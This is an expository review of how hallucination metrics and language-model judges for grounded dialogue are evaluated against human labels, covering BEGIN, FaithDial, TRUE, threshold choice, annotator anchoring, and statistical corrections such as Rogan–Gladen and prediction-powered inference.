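Dziri and colleagues used BEGIN's human labels to test eight metrics, including Q² and measures of word overlap and similarity in meaning. They also trained classifiers, mostly on NLI data, to assign BEGIN's three labels. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

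They evaluated the classifiers by F1, which combines two rates. Precision P is the share of responses given a label that really have it, and recall R is the share of responses with that label that the classifier finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

averaged over the three labels. No classifier exceeded 46%. The best was a T5 model trained on 8,000 examples that Dziri and colleagues had constructed for the purpose, partly by swapping names, verbs, or subjects and objects in snippets. Models trained on MNLI, a much larger general NLI dataset, reached only 35–36%.

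The paper compares these results with the annotators' 96.4%, but that figure is inflated and measures precision, not F1. The highest precision of any classifier was 50.5%, so the gap is still very large.

The scores for the NLI-trained models also depend on how their labels were converted to BEGIN's. Dziri and colleagues mapped "entailment" to attributable, "contradiction" to not attributable and "neutral" to generic. But a typical hallucination adds something that the snippet neither supports nor contradicts, so an NLI model should label it neutral, which the conversion wrongly changes to generic. Only 6.4% of BEGIN's responses are generic, yet that label counts for a third of the average. The conversion can't fully explain the low scores, since the models trained directly on the three BEGIN labels also did poorly.

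Dziri and colleagues' more lasting finding is that the metrics partly measured word overlap. They grouped the responses by the length of their copied passages. On every metric, unsupported responses that copied heavily from the snippet scored higher on average than supported responses that paraphrased it. Among the paraphrased responses, only Q² still clearly separated the supported from the unsupported.

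A metric that rewards copied wording can mislead researchers who use it to choose between dialogue models. CTRL, the model with control tokens, learned to copy its snippet, so such a metric would favour it for its borrowed wording as well as its better support. FaithDial's editors had to paraphrase, which would lower their scores even when their replies were fully supported.

Scores also fell with longer snippets. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, supported and unsupported responses got almost the same scores. The difference was clearer on Wizard of Wikipedia, which has much shorter snippets. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

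Other tests support the explanation, at least partly. With much larger models, *TRUE* found that its three best metrics got worse on source texts longer than 200 tokens, although two still worked fairly well beyond 500. Truncation causes some of the loss. Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI metric used only the first 800 characters of each source, while the average CMU-DoG snippet has roughly 1,300. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters improved their results on summaries, but raising it to 3,200 made them worse again because many inputs were then too long for the model's configuration.

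### Results on three dialogue datasets

*TRUE* labels only whether a text is consistent with its source, which avoids the conversion problem in BEGIN. It evaluates metrics by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen supported response higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect metric gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%.

Suppose three supported responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each supported response with each unsupported one gives six pairs. The supported response scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

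These are the AUCs on TRUE's dialogue sets:

| Metric | BEGIN, first version | Q² dataset | DialFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| SummaC | 82.0 | 77.4 | 84.1 |
| Q² | 79.7 | 80.9 | 86.1 |
| Average of these three metrics | 86.2 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Word overlap | 86.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 87.9 | 70.0 | 64.2 |

The NLI model and the version of Q² in this test used T5 models with 11 billion parameters. Q² did best on the dataset of the same name, which its inventors had selected and labelled, but it also had the highest score of any single metric on DialFact. The three metrics combined scored higher than any one alone on all three datasets, so their errors must partly differ.

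BEGIN is the exception, since simple word overlap did better there than any of the three more elaborate metrics. *TRUE* attributes this to how much the responses copied from their snippets. On a scale from 0 to 1, supported responses in BEGIN had an average word overlap of 0.55 with their snippets, against 0.21 for the others, so counting shared words is almost enough to identify the supported ones. The gap was smaller in the Q² dataset (0.37 against 0.26) and in DialFact (0.39 against 0.25).

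The labels probably contributed to this difference. *TRUE* counts generic and off-topic responses in BEGIN as inconsistent, and an off-topic response, such as a reply about rayon to a snippet about Toyota, will share few words with its source. The Q² annotators instead selected unsupported responses that seemed clear and coherent.

Higher word overlap with the source can be a sign of hallucination. Faujdar and Kadvani found this in the dialogue section of HaluEval, another benchmark, which contains hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote to sound plausible. Treating overlap as a sign of hallucination gave an AUC of 61. Under the usual assumption that overlap indicates support, the AUC would be 39, which is worse than guessing.

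### From a good ranking to a correct decision

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing metrics, but anyone who wants to label responses has to choose one. If scores above 0.5 count as supported, four of the five labels in the example are correct. If the metric gave exactly half these scores on another dataset, perhaps because the snippets are longer, the order would be the same, so the AUC would still be 83. But every score would be below 0.5, so every response would be labeled unsupported and only two of the five labels would be correct.

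*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. For each of nine datasets from *TRUE*, it set every metric's decision rule using the other eight and measured accuracy on the one left out. The first row below shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, calculated from the label shares in *TRUE*.

| Method | BEGIN, first version | Q² dataset | DialFact |
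|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 66.3% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| NLI model | 79.1% | 60.5% | 70.4% |
| SummaC | 80.3% | 63.9% | 69.3% |
| Q² | 76.0% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| BERTScore | 78.9% | 48.3% | 61.5% |

On the Q² dataset, the NLI model had a respectable AUC of 72.7, but its decisions were less than three points more accurate than labelling every response as consistent. BERTScore was less accurate than that rule. Across all nine datasets, the NLI model had the highest average AUC and the Q² metric had the highest average accuracy. Opitz suggests that Q² was more accurate because its scores were spread more evenly, while the NLI model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which may make it harder to find a threshold that works on other datasets.

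Setting the threshold on labelled examples from the same dataset usually helped. With the same fitting method, the average accuracy of all eleven metrics rose from 64% to 72%. So even a researcher who plans to use an automatic metric would benefit from labelling some responses by hand.

A poorly placed threshold also biases the estimated hallucination rate. In their own test, Honovich and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent responses. Q² labelled 77.3% of the responses correctly and the plain NLI model 65.3%. Both mislabelled consistent responses more often than inconsistent ones. The NLI model correctly labelled 83.7% of the inconsistent responses but only 46.8% of the consistent ones. The estimated hallucination rate would therefore have been about 68% with the NLI model and about 59% with Q², when the true rate was 50%.

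Comparing whole systems is easier than judging single responses, because a metric can misjudge many responses and still put the systems in the right order. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems in which 5% to 25% of responses were inconsistent. The systems' average Q² scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results, and even word overlap reached 0.88. But the simulated systems drew on the same pool of responses. Real systems also differ in how much they copy, which could distort the scores of a metric that rewards shared wording.

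### Training on human dialogue labels

General NLI datasets contain few greetings or remarks about surfing, so Dziri and colleagues built a training set, FaithCritic, from the FaithDial labels. It contains about 14,000 Wizard of Wikipedia responses that workers had labelled as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful responses, most of them edited. A model trained on this data classifies a response as faithful or not.

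They trained the same model, RoBERTa, on FaithCritic and on three other datasets. DNLI and DECODE cover contradictions in dialogue. The table shows accuracy, and in most cells the model had no training on the dataset in that column:

| Training data | Tested on MNLI | Tested on BEGIN | Tested on FaithCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 62.5% | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| DNLI | 52.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| MNLI | 93.1% | 61.1% | 81.6% |
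| FaithCritic | 74.7% | 71.6% | 86.5% |

The classifier trained on FaithCritic scored best on BEGIN, by more than ten points. Those trained on the two dialogue datasets did badly, perhaps because a response can be unsupported without contradicting anything. However, about 70% of the responses in the final version of BEGIN are not attributable. If the test had a similar mix, a classifier that labelled every response as not attributable would have scored about as well as the one trained on FaithCritic.

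There is a more serious problem with using this classifier to evaluate models trained on FaithDial. All of its hallucinated examples were original responses, while most of its faithful examples came from the editors. It could therefore learn to recognize the editors' style as well as actual support. Dziri and colleagues published both the classifier's estimates and human judgements of 200 responses per model, which makes it possible to compare them:

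| Model | Trained on | Hallucinated, by the classifier | Hallucinated, by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| T5 with control tokens | Wizard of Wikipedia | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| T5 | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| T5 with control tokens | FaithDial | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| T5 with contrastive training | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% |

The classifier's hallucination rates were fairly close to the human rates for models trained on the original conversations. For models trained on FaithDial, it found only a small fraction of the hallucinations that people did. The human sample's margin of error, about six points, is too small to explain the difference. Both the classifier and the human labels showed that training on FaithDial reduced hallucination, but the classifier greatly overstated the reduction. On CMU-DoG, it measured a drop of 74 points, compared with 20 in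 the human labels.

### Where metrics and human schemes measure different things

Some disagreements between metrics and people come from different definitions. Q² deliberately discards questions about the speaker's opinions and experiences, but the audit counts those opinions and experiences as hallucination. In the first surfing reply, the wizard says that they love to surf and find it exhilarating to ride on the forward face of a wave. Q² would drop any question with "I" as its subject. A question about the forward face of the wave would have a matching answer in the snippet, so the reply could get a high score even though the audit labels it partial hallucination.

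This probably contributed to an odd result in FaithDial. A T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia had a Q² score of 75.2, only 4.3 points below the same model trained on FaithDial, but the two models' hallucination rates in the human ratings differed by more than 30 points. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² may not be robust to partial hallucinations. Both the filter and the averaging would make Q² miss such hallucinations.

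The filter doesn't catch every opinion either. One system replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", which accurately describes the colour. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", which passed the filter because it has no personal pronoun. The answer from the reply was "my favorite color", which did not match the snippet. Honovich and colleagues count this as an error by the metric, but an annotator using the audit's scheme would have called the reply a partial hallucination, so whether the metric was wrong depends on which definition the researcher applies.

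The metrics also handle generic responses poorly. On BEGIN, Q² could not distinguish them from unsupported responses, and measures of word overlap and similarity typically scored them lower than unsupported ones. Optimizing a model for these scores could favor an invented detail over "I don't know about that".

None of these metrics can detect an uncooperative response, because they compare the response with the snippet and do not use the other speaker's question. The reply that gave a definition of marketing to someone who couldn't find a job would get a very high entailment score. Among the T5 models trained only on FaithDial, the one with control tokens had the best Q² score, 81.5, but human raters gave it the lowest score for cooperativeness.

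Adding the conversation to the premise, as Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI metric did, would not solve this, because it treats the history as evidence. A reply that merely repeats the other speaker's claim could then count as supported, even though the audit accepts only the snippet as evidence. Relevance would need a separate measure.

*HuDEx* (2025) trained a hallucination detector partly on FaithDial, after removing the generic and uncooperative responses to make the task yes-or-no. This makes the labels clearer, but it doesn't prepare the detector for these responses, which real systems do produce.

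### When the human label is wrong

Human labels contain mistakes too, and metrics can help find them. *TRUE* manually rechecked 80 examples that all three of its best metrics had apparently misclassified, and judged the original human label wrong in 35 of them (44%). It found wrong labels in 27 of 100 examples that one or two of the metrics had missed, and in 10 of 100 chosen at random.

The random sample gives the best estimate of the overall error rate, with a Wilson interval of about 6% to 17%. The examples came from summaries, paraphrases and fact checks as well as dialogue, so the rate for dialogue alone could differ. The re-readers also applied *TRUE*'s definition, which excludes opinions, so they may have counted some labels as errors that were correct under an older scheme.

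Even so, an error rate of 10% would limit how high any metric could score. If a dataset had equal numbers of supported and unsupported responses, and 10% of its labels were wrong at random, a perfect metric would agree with only 90% of the labels, and its AUC would also be about 90. The combined metrics in *TRUE* reached 90.4 on DialFact. Part of the remaining gap between metrics and human labels may therefore come from labeling errors.

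The results also suggest that researchers could check an audit efficiently by starting with responses where several metrics agree with each other but not with the annotator. In *TRUE*, such cases were over four times as likely to be mislabeled as randomly chosen ones. This check would miss errors that annotators and metrics both make. Correcting only the labels that conflict with the metrics would also make the metrics look better than they are, so researchers still need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

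### Specialised checkers in 2025 and 2026

Later checkers were smaller and more accurate. In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a 435-million-parameter model on real system output, using labels inferred from several older metrics. Its AUC on *TRUE* averaged 84.8, excluding the fact-verification datasets, compared with 81.5 for the 11-billion-parameter NLI model. Its dialogue training data came from the same two systems as the Q² dataset, which may have given it an advantage on that dataset.

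MiniCheck, another small model, was trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested it on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies and found it only slightly less accurate than GPT-4o, but much faster and cheaper. In *InFi-Check* (2026), a specialised checker reached an average F1 of 83.7% on six datasets, against 85.9% for GPT-5. Two of the six contain summaries of spoken dialogue. The checker matched GPT-5 on broadcast interviews (80.4% against 80.2%) but scored nine points lower on meetings.

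The main public comparison is now LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labelled datasets. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes the task as judging whether evidence documents support a statement. The leaderboard scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reported that the best published system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45% and that the top five were within about one point of each other. All five are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

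Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker of their own, which combines three commercial models and scored 79.51%. Its 95% interval is about two points wide, so it is indistinguishable from the leaders. Their more useful result is a breakdown of errors, which compares the combined system with one of its decision models used alone:

| Type of text | Supported accepted, single model | Unsupported caught, single model | Supported accepted, combined | Unsupported caught, combined |
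|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of interviews | 97.7% | 47.1% | 91.3% | 58.1% |
| Summaries of meetings | 97.3% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| News summaries of several sentences | 97.4% | 36.8% | 95.0% | 57.9% |

The single model accepted nearly all supported claims but missed more than half of the unsupported ones in interviews and news. Many of its news errors came from missing one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, the same weakness that averaging caused in Q². The combined system correctly classified 15 news summaries that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time. The exact rates are uncertain because only 57 news summaries were unsupported.

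These error rates would be a problem for auditing a reliable dialogue system. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 responses are unsupported and the single model performs as it did on interviews. It would catch about 14 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 22 supported responses, so most of its flags would be wrong and it would miss about half of the unsupported responses.

LLM-AggreFact contains summaries of dialogue but no dialogue responses, so a checker's rank on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well it handles opinions, questions or fragments. Recent results for responses come mostly from HaluEval. Faujdar and Kadvani obtained an AUC of 71 on its dialogue section with an NLI model, and 75 when they combined the model with a similarity measure. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 94 for a model fine-tuned on HaluEval.

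That result is less impressive than it looks, because the model's F1 on dialogue fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 when the researchers removed the knowledge text from the input. The model could evidently detect most of the hallucinated replies without the source, perhaps from the way ChatGPT had written them. A person labelling the same replies would need the source to judge whether it supported them.

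## Language models as judges, corrected by a small human sample

An entailment metric takes two texts and returns a score, so a researcher can't give it a definition of "uncooperative" or specify whether an opinion needs support. A language-model judge can take written instructions and everything a human annotator would see, including the conversation. Judges match human labels well on some tasks, but their errors often lean in one direction and vary with the prompt and the system being tested. Researchers can use a small random sample of human labels to measure this bias and remove it from an estimated hallucination rate.

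### Prompting a judge

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o with a short prompt to decide whether a passage supported a sentence that cited it. The prompt contains a warning that fluent statements can hide slight inaccuracies, the "according to" test that AIS also uses, and one-line definitions of full, partial and no support. The sentence and the passage follow, and the model returns one of the three labels without an explanation.

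To adapt this to the 2022 audit, a researcher would also give the model the conversation and the five definitions, and have it answer the audit's questions in order. The judge could then try to apply the label "uncooperative". For example, when judging the reply that defined marketing to someone looking for work, it would have the apprentice's question, which an NLI metric would not.

Examples in the prompt can help where definitions are unclear. For CogniBench, Tang and colleagues collected GPT-4's typical mistakes, such as accepting a true statement that the context never mentioned, and added contrasting examples. They also ran each prompt five times and took the majority label, which multiplies the cost by five.

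### One judge, two definitions

The definition in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on their 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, which people had labelled for factual correctness. The two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on the 300 answers that both labelled. The table gives the kappas of five judges with the main annotator for a first prompt about support from the reference answer and a second about factual correctness, as ranges over answers from three models:

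| Judge | Prompt about support | Prompt about factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

When GPT-5.4 judged Mistral-7B's answers with the first prompt, it marked 144 correct answers as hallucinated and missed no real hallucinations. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, adding structure to the first prompt brought no detectable improvement, and shortening the second did no harm. The gain therefore came from the definition, not the amount of instruction. Llama-3-8B was an exception. With the second prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers.

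For grounded dialogue, support is the right criterion, so many of GPT-5.4's apparent errors would be correct labels. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers, the false-positive rate under the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same with both prompts, perhaps because it accepted true additions under each. Accepting them helped its score in this study but would be a fault in an audit that counts every unsupported statement. The study has no human labels for support, so it can't show which judge would be best at labelling grounded dialogue.

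### Agreement on conversations

Studies of judges on dialogue mostly use their own labels, and none of the studies below tests the audit's five. The label closest to "uncooperative" is in *SimXAI* (2026), which covers conversations that explain a model's predictions about sentiment or heart rate. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 90% of labels for whether a response was faithful to a tool's output, and on more than 80% for whether an answer was coherent with the earlier conversation. On whether a user's query depended on the earlier conversation, agreement was about 90% for sentiment but 77% for heart rate. These are raw percentages, so agreement could look weaker after correcting for chance.

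Fine distinctions were harder to label in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. One expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of these. On a four-way label for what happened to the chatbot's original claim, the judge's kappa with the expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between the two experts. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself rather than in the judge.

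Another of its results makes that doubtful. On responses where both experts agreed, which should have been the easy ones, the judge chose their label only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the four categories were merged into two, based on whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim. Two kappas can evidently be similar even when the errors are on quite different responses.

A judge can also get the average right while mislabelling many individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 scored a student policy assistant from 0 to 2 for how well retrieved text supported its answers. The averages were nearly identical, at 1.63 and 1.67, but the weighted kappa was only 0.40. This may not matter to someone who only wants a single rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. They may not cancel for the next system, though, and on correctness the same judge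 gave higher scores than people did (1.44 against 1.24).

For hallucination in real chat conversations, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* concluded that language models without extra tools were not yet adequate detectors.

### Is partial support the weak point?

The largest comparison of human and model support labels covered here comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Thakur and colleagues took answers from 45 systems on 36 topics and had assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, label sentences by how well the first passage they cited supported them. The three labels correspond closely to entailed, partial hallucination and full hallucination.

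On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch and made 6,742 judgements. GPT-4o gave the same label in 56% of cases, which works out to a kappa of about 0.33. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before making 4,165 judgements, and the match rose to 72%. Applied to the published counts, the earlier formula for agreement on a single label gives these results:

| Label | Share by people, from scratch | Share by GPT-4o, same sentences | Agreement, from scratch | Agreement, label shown |
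|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% | 70% | 81% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% | 39% | 65% |
| No support | 35% | 18% | 52% | 64% |

When people worked from scratch, about five in six of their disagreements with GPT-4o had "partial" on one side. In the most common type, which made up 15% of all judgements, GPT-4o labelled a sentence partly supported and the assessor labelled it unsupported. GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" because a passage shared a sentence's theme, even if it supported none of the content.

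The assessors made mistakes too, often by overlooking a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. On those from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. This is a good reason not to treat one assessor's label as the truth, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was more accurate overall, because only one person did the relabeling and the sample contained only disagreements.

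Llama 3.1 405B, which also relabelled these cases, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. Both models chose "partial" for about half of the cases. A second model is therefore a poor way to settle disagreements between a model and human assessors.

As with the older metrics, it was easier to rank systems than to label sentences. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was above 0.79 between the human and automatic scores of the 45 systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which kept the three labels and used GPT-OSS 120B as the judge.

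### Seeing the model's label first

The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% suggests that people are more likely to choose a label they have already seen (anchoring). The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two conditions covered different topics and the second set may have been easier. GPT-4o's label may also have prompted some assessors to look again and find text they would have missed. The experiment can't show how much of the extra agreement came from undue influence and how much from real correction.

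*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed anchoring more directly, among crowd workers who received a model's suggestions for a deliberately ambiguous task. It leaves open whether experts would resist the suggestions better.

The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) made their own judgement before they saw the model's. This kept their first label independent, while the researchers could still use the model to find omissions. For example, annotators had not marked the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian. A rate estimate should use only the first label.

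### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose that a judge marks 52% of 10,000 responses as hallucinated. Researchers then draw another 200 responses at random from the same source, and both people and the judge label them:

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| People: not hallucinated | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

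The judge's *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of hallucinated responses that it marks, here 100/120 or 83.3%. Its *specificity* q₀ is the share of the other responses that it correctly leaves unmarked, 76/80 or 95%. If the true hallucination rate is θ, the share p that the judge marks should be

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where the first term covers correct marks and the second false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and originally corrected the results of imperfect medical tests:

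θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.52 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.60.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to language-model judges. With n responses labelled only by the judge, and with m₁ hallucinated and m₀ other responses in the audit, the basic form of their margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

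In the example this is 5.8 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the 200 human labels alone.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.78 here. A judge that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of response would have a J of only 0.2, so a one-point error in p would become a five-point error in the estimate. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition.

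Rare hallucinations are even harder to estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. Its judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, so it would mark about 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were. The paper sets the estimate to zero whenever the judge marks fewer than that. But the 3.2% is based on only three errors in 94 pairs, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. An audit of a dialogue system that hallucinates in 3% of responses would have the same problem.

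*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a judge of assistants that carry out transactions over several turns. The judge found only about a fifth of the known types of fault. If a judge with that sensitivity marks 10% of conversations as faulty, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact error rates. In one set of conversations the judge marked none as faulty, so no formula can recover the true rate for that set.

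### Prediction-powered inference

There is a simpler correction that doesn't need the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for many kinds of scientific data, takes the judge's average over the large sample and adds the average difference between people and judge on the audited one. Let Ŷ be the judge's label and Y the human label, with 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise. For n responses with only the judge's label and m audited ones, the estimate is

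θ = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ).

In the example, people corrected the judge upwards on 20 of the 200 audited responses (10%) and downwards on 4 (2%). The average difference is 8 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 52% to 60%.

The margin of error has two sources. The judge's average contributes a variance of 0.52 × 0.48 / 10,000, which is about 0.00002. The individual differences are +1, −1 or 0, so their variance is 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.08² = 0.1136, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00057. The margin is therefore

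1.96 × √(0.00002 + 0.00057) ≈ 4.8 points.

The 200 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 60%, but with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 6.8 points. PPI is more precise because people and the judge usually agree, so the differences between their labels vary less than the human labels do. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI also has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples.

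Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. The margin would be 5.2 points if the judge labeled only 2,000 responses, and still 4.7 points if it labeled an unlimited number. Paying for far more automatic labels therefore makes little sense while the audit stays at 200 responses.

Plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If people and GPT-4o disagreed as they did at TREC, they would differ on about 26% of items, counting both partial support and no support as "hallucinated". An audit with 200 human labels and 10,000 automatic ones would then have a margin of error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone.

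*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ:

θ = (1/m) Σ Yⱼ + λ × (judge's average on the n responses − judge's average on the m audited ones).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The method sets λ from the data to minimize the variance. In the worked example, the best λ is about 0.74 and reduces the margin from 4.8 to 4.4 points. With GPT-4o's agreement at TREC, the best λ would be about 0.46 and the margin would be 6.0 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic evaluation metrics and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the metric is biased.

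The calculation also works for the audit's five labels if researchers treat each as a separate yes-or-no question. With plain PPI, the five estimates add up to 100%, because each correction moves a response from one label to another. The estimate for a rare label will remain imprecise. If 3% of responses were uncooperative and the judge flagged only a fifth of them and no other responses, the margin would be about 2.1 points, slightly narrower than the 2.4 points from the human labels alone.

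### What the judge saves

A margin of 4.8 points would take about 405 human labels without a judge, so the judge in the example replaces about 205 labels, or roughly four hours of work at the fastest speed in the AIS study. That saving is modest for a single audit, and setting up a judge also takes human labels. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 labels to tune its judge's prompt and another 108 to check it. For one small audit, labeling 400 responses by hand could easily be less work.

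Model judges save much more human work when every item needs its own label. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), on systems that write reports with citations, needed 25,032 labels for whether a document supported a sentence. GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of them, with a precision and recall of about 0.81 on 1,000 pairs that people had also judged. Even at the fastest AIS speed, those 7,961 labels would have taken a person about 160 hours. But PPI corrects only the average, not the individual labels, so a dataset that relies on them keeps the judge's mistakes.

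### When the correction fails

PPI assumes that the audited responses are a random sample of the responses the estimate describes. Suppose the researchers in the example had checked only responses that the judge marked as hallucinated. They would have found 4 errors in 104 but none of the 20 hallucinations that the judge missed, and they would have lowered the estimate from 52% to about 48% when the true rate was 60%. Researchers can audit some groups more heavily than others if they weight the results by how often each group occurs.

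An old audit can fail in the same way if the hallucination rate has changed since. Lee and colleagues show that PPI then becomes biased, while the error-rate correction still works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. This is the main reason to prefer the error-rate correction despite its wider margin.

Responses used to improve the prompt can't be reused for the audit either. In the study with 540 tuning labels, one judge had a weighted kappa of 0.71 with people on both the tuning sample and new items. Another judge's kappa fell from 0.56 on the tuning sample to 0.35 on new items. Auditing the second judge on its tuning sample would have overstated its agreement with people, and the correction would probably have been too small.

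Errors in the human labels carry over into the estimate. The students and the crowd workers in the 2022 audit differed by 12.4 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, so their labels would have produced quite different corrections for the same judge. The margin of 4.8 points does not include this uncertainty.

Human annotators can also share a bias. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators reject a summary for one unsupported sentence, as the usual definition requires. Five language models labeled each sentence, and the researchers compared the human label for the whole summary with the lowest and the average sentence score. The human labels followed the average more closely with all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two. The researchers then reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had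 called faithful, and found that 61 (78%) were unsupported. These were the most suspicious cases, so 78% is not the general error rate.

The equivalent mistake in dialogue would be to label a partial hallucination as entailed. It may be less common there, because replies are short and the audit's first question is directly about unsupported information. If a judge flagged partial hallucinations that the annotators missed, the correction would remove these true hallucinations from the estimate.

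Anchoring is especially misleading because it makes the result look more precise. If the annotators in the example had seen the judge's labels and accepted half of its errors, they would have corrected 5% of responses upwards and 1% downwards. The estimate would be 56% with a margin of only 3.5 points, so the interval would exclude the true rate of 60%.

The correction also applies only to the judge and prompt used to measure it. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 overestimated the share of hallucinated answers from Mistral-7B by 48 percentage points with the first prompt and by 8 with the second. A correction measured with the first prompt would be useless with the second, and an unannounced update to a commercial model could have a similar effect. Researchers should settle on the model version and prompt before the audit, and repeat the audit if either changes.

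The same judge can have different error rates on different systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions. Its Youden's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09, barely better than chance, on answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler applied the error rates from one model to both, one comparison showed the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Comparing two dialogue systems therefore requires auditing each one. At 200 responses per system, this takes about eight hours of labelling at the fastest AIS speed.
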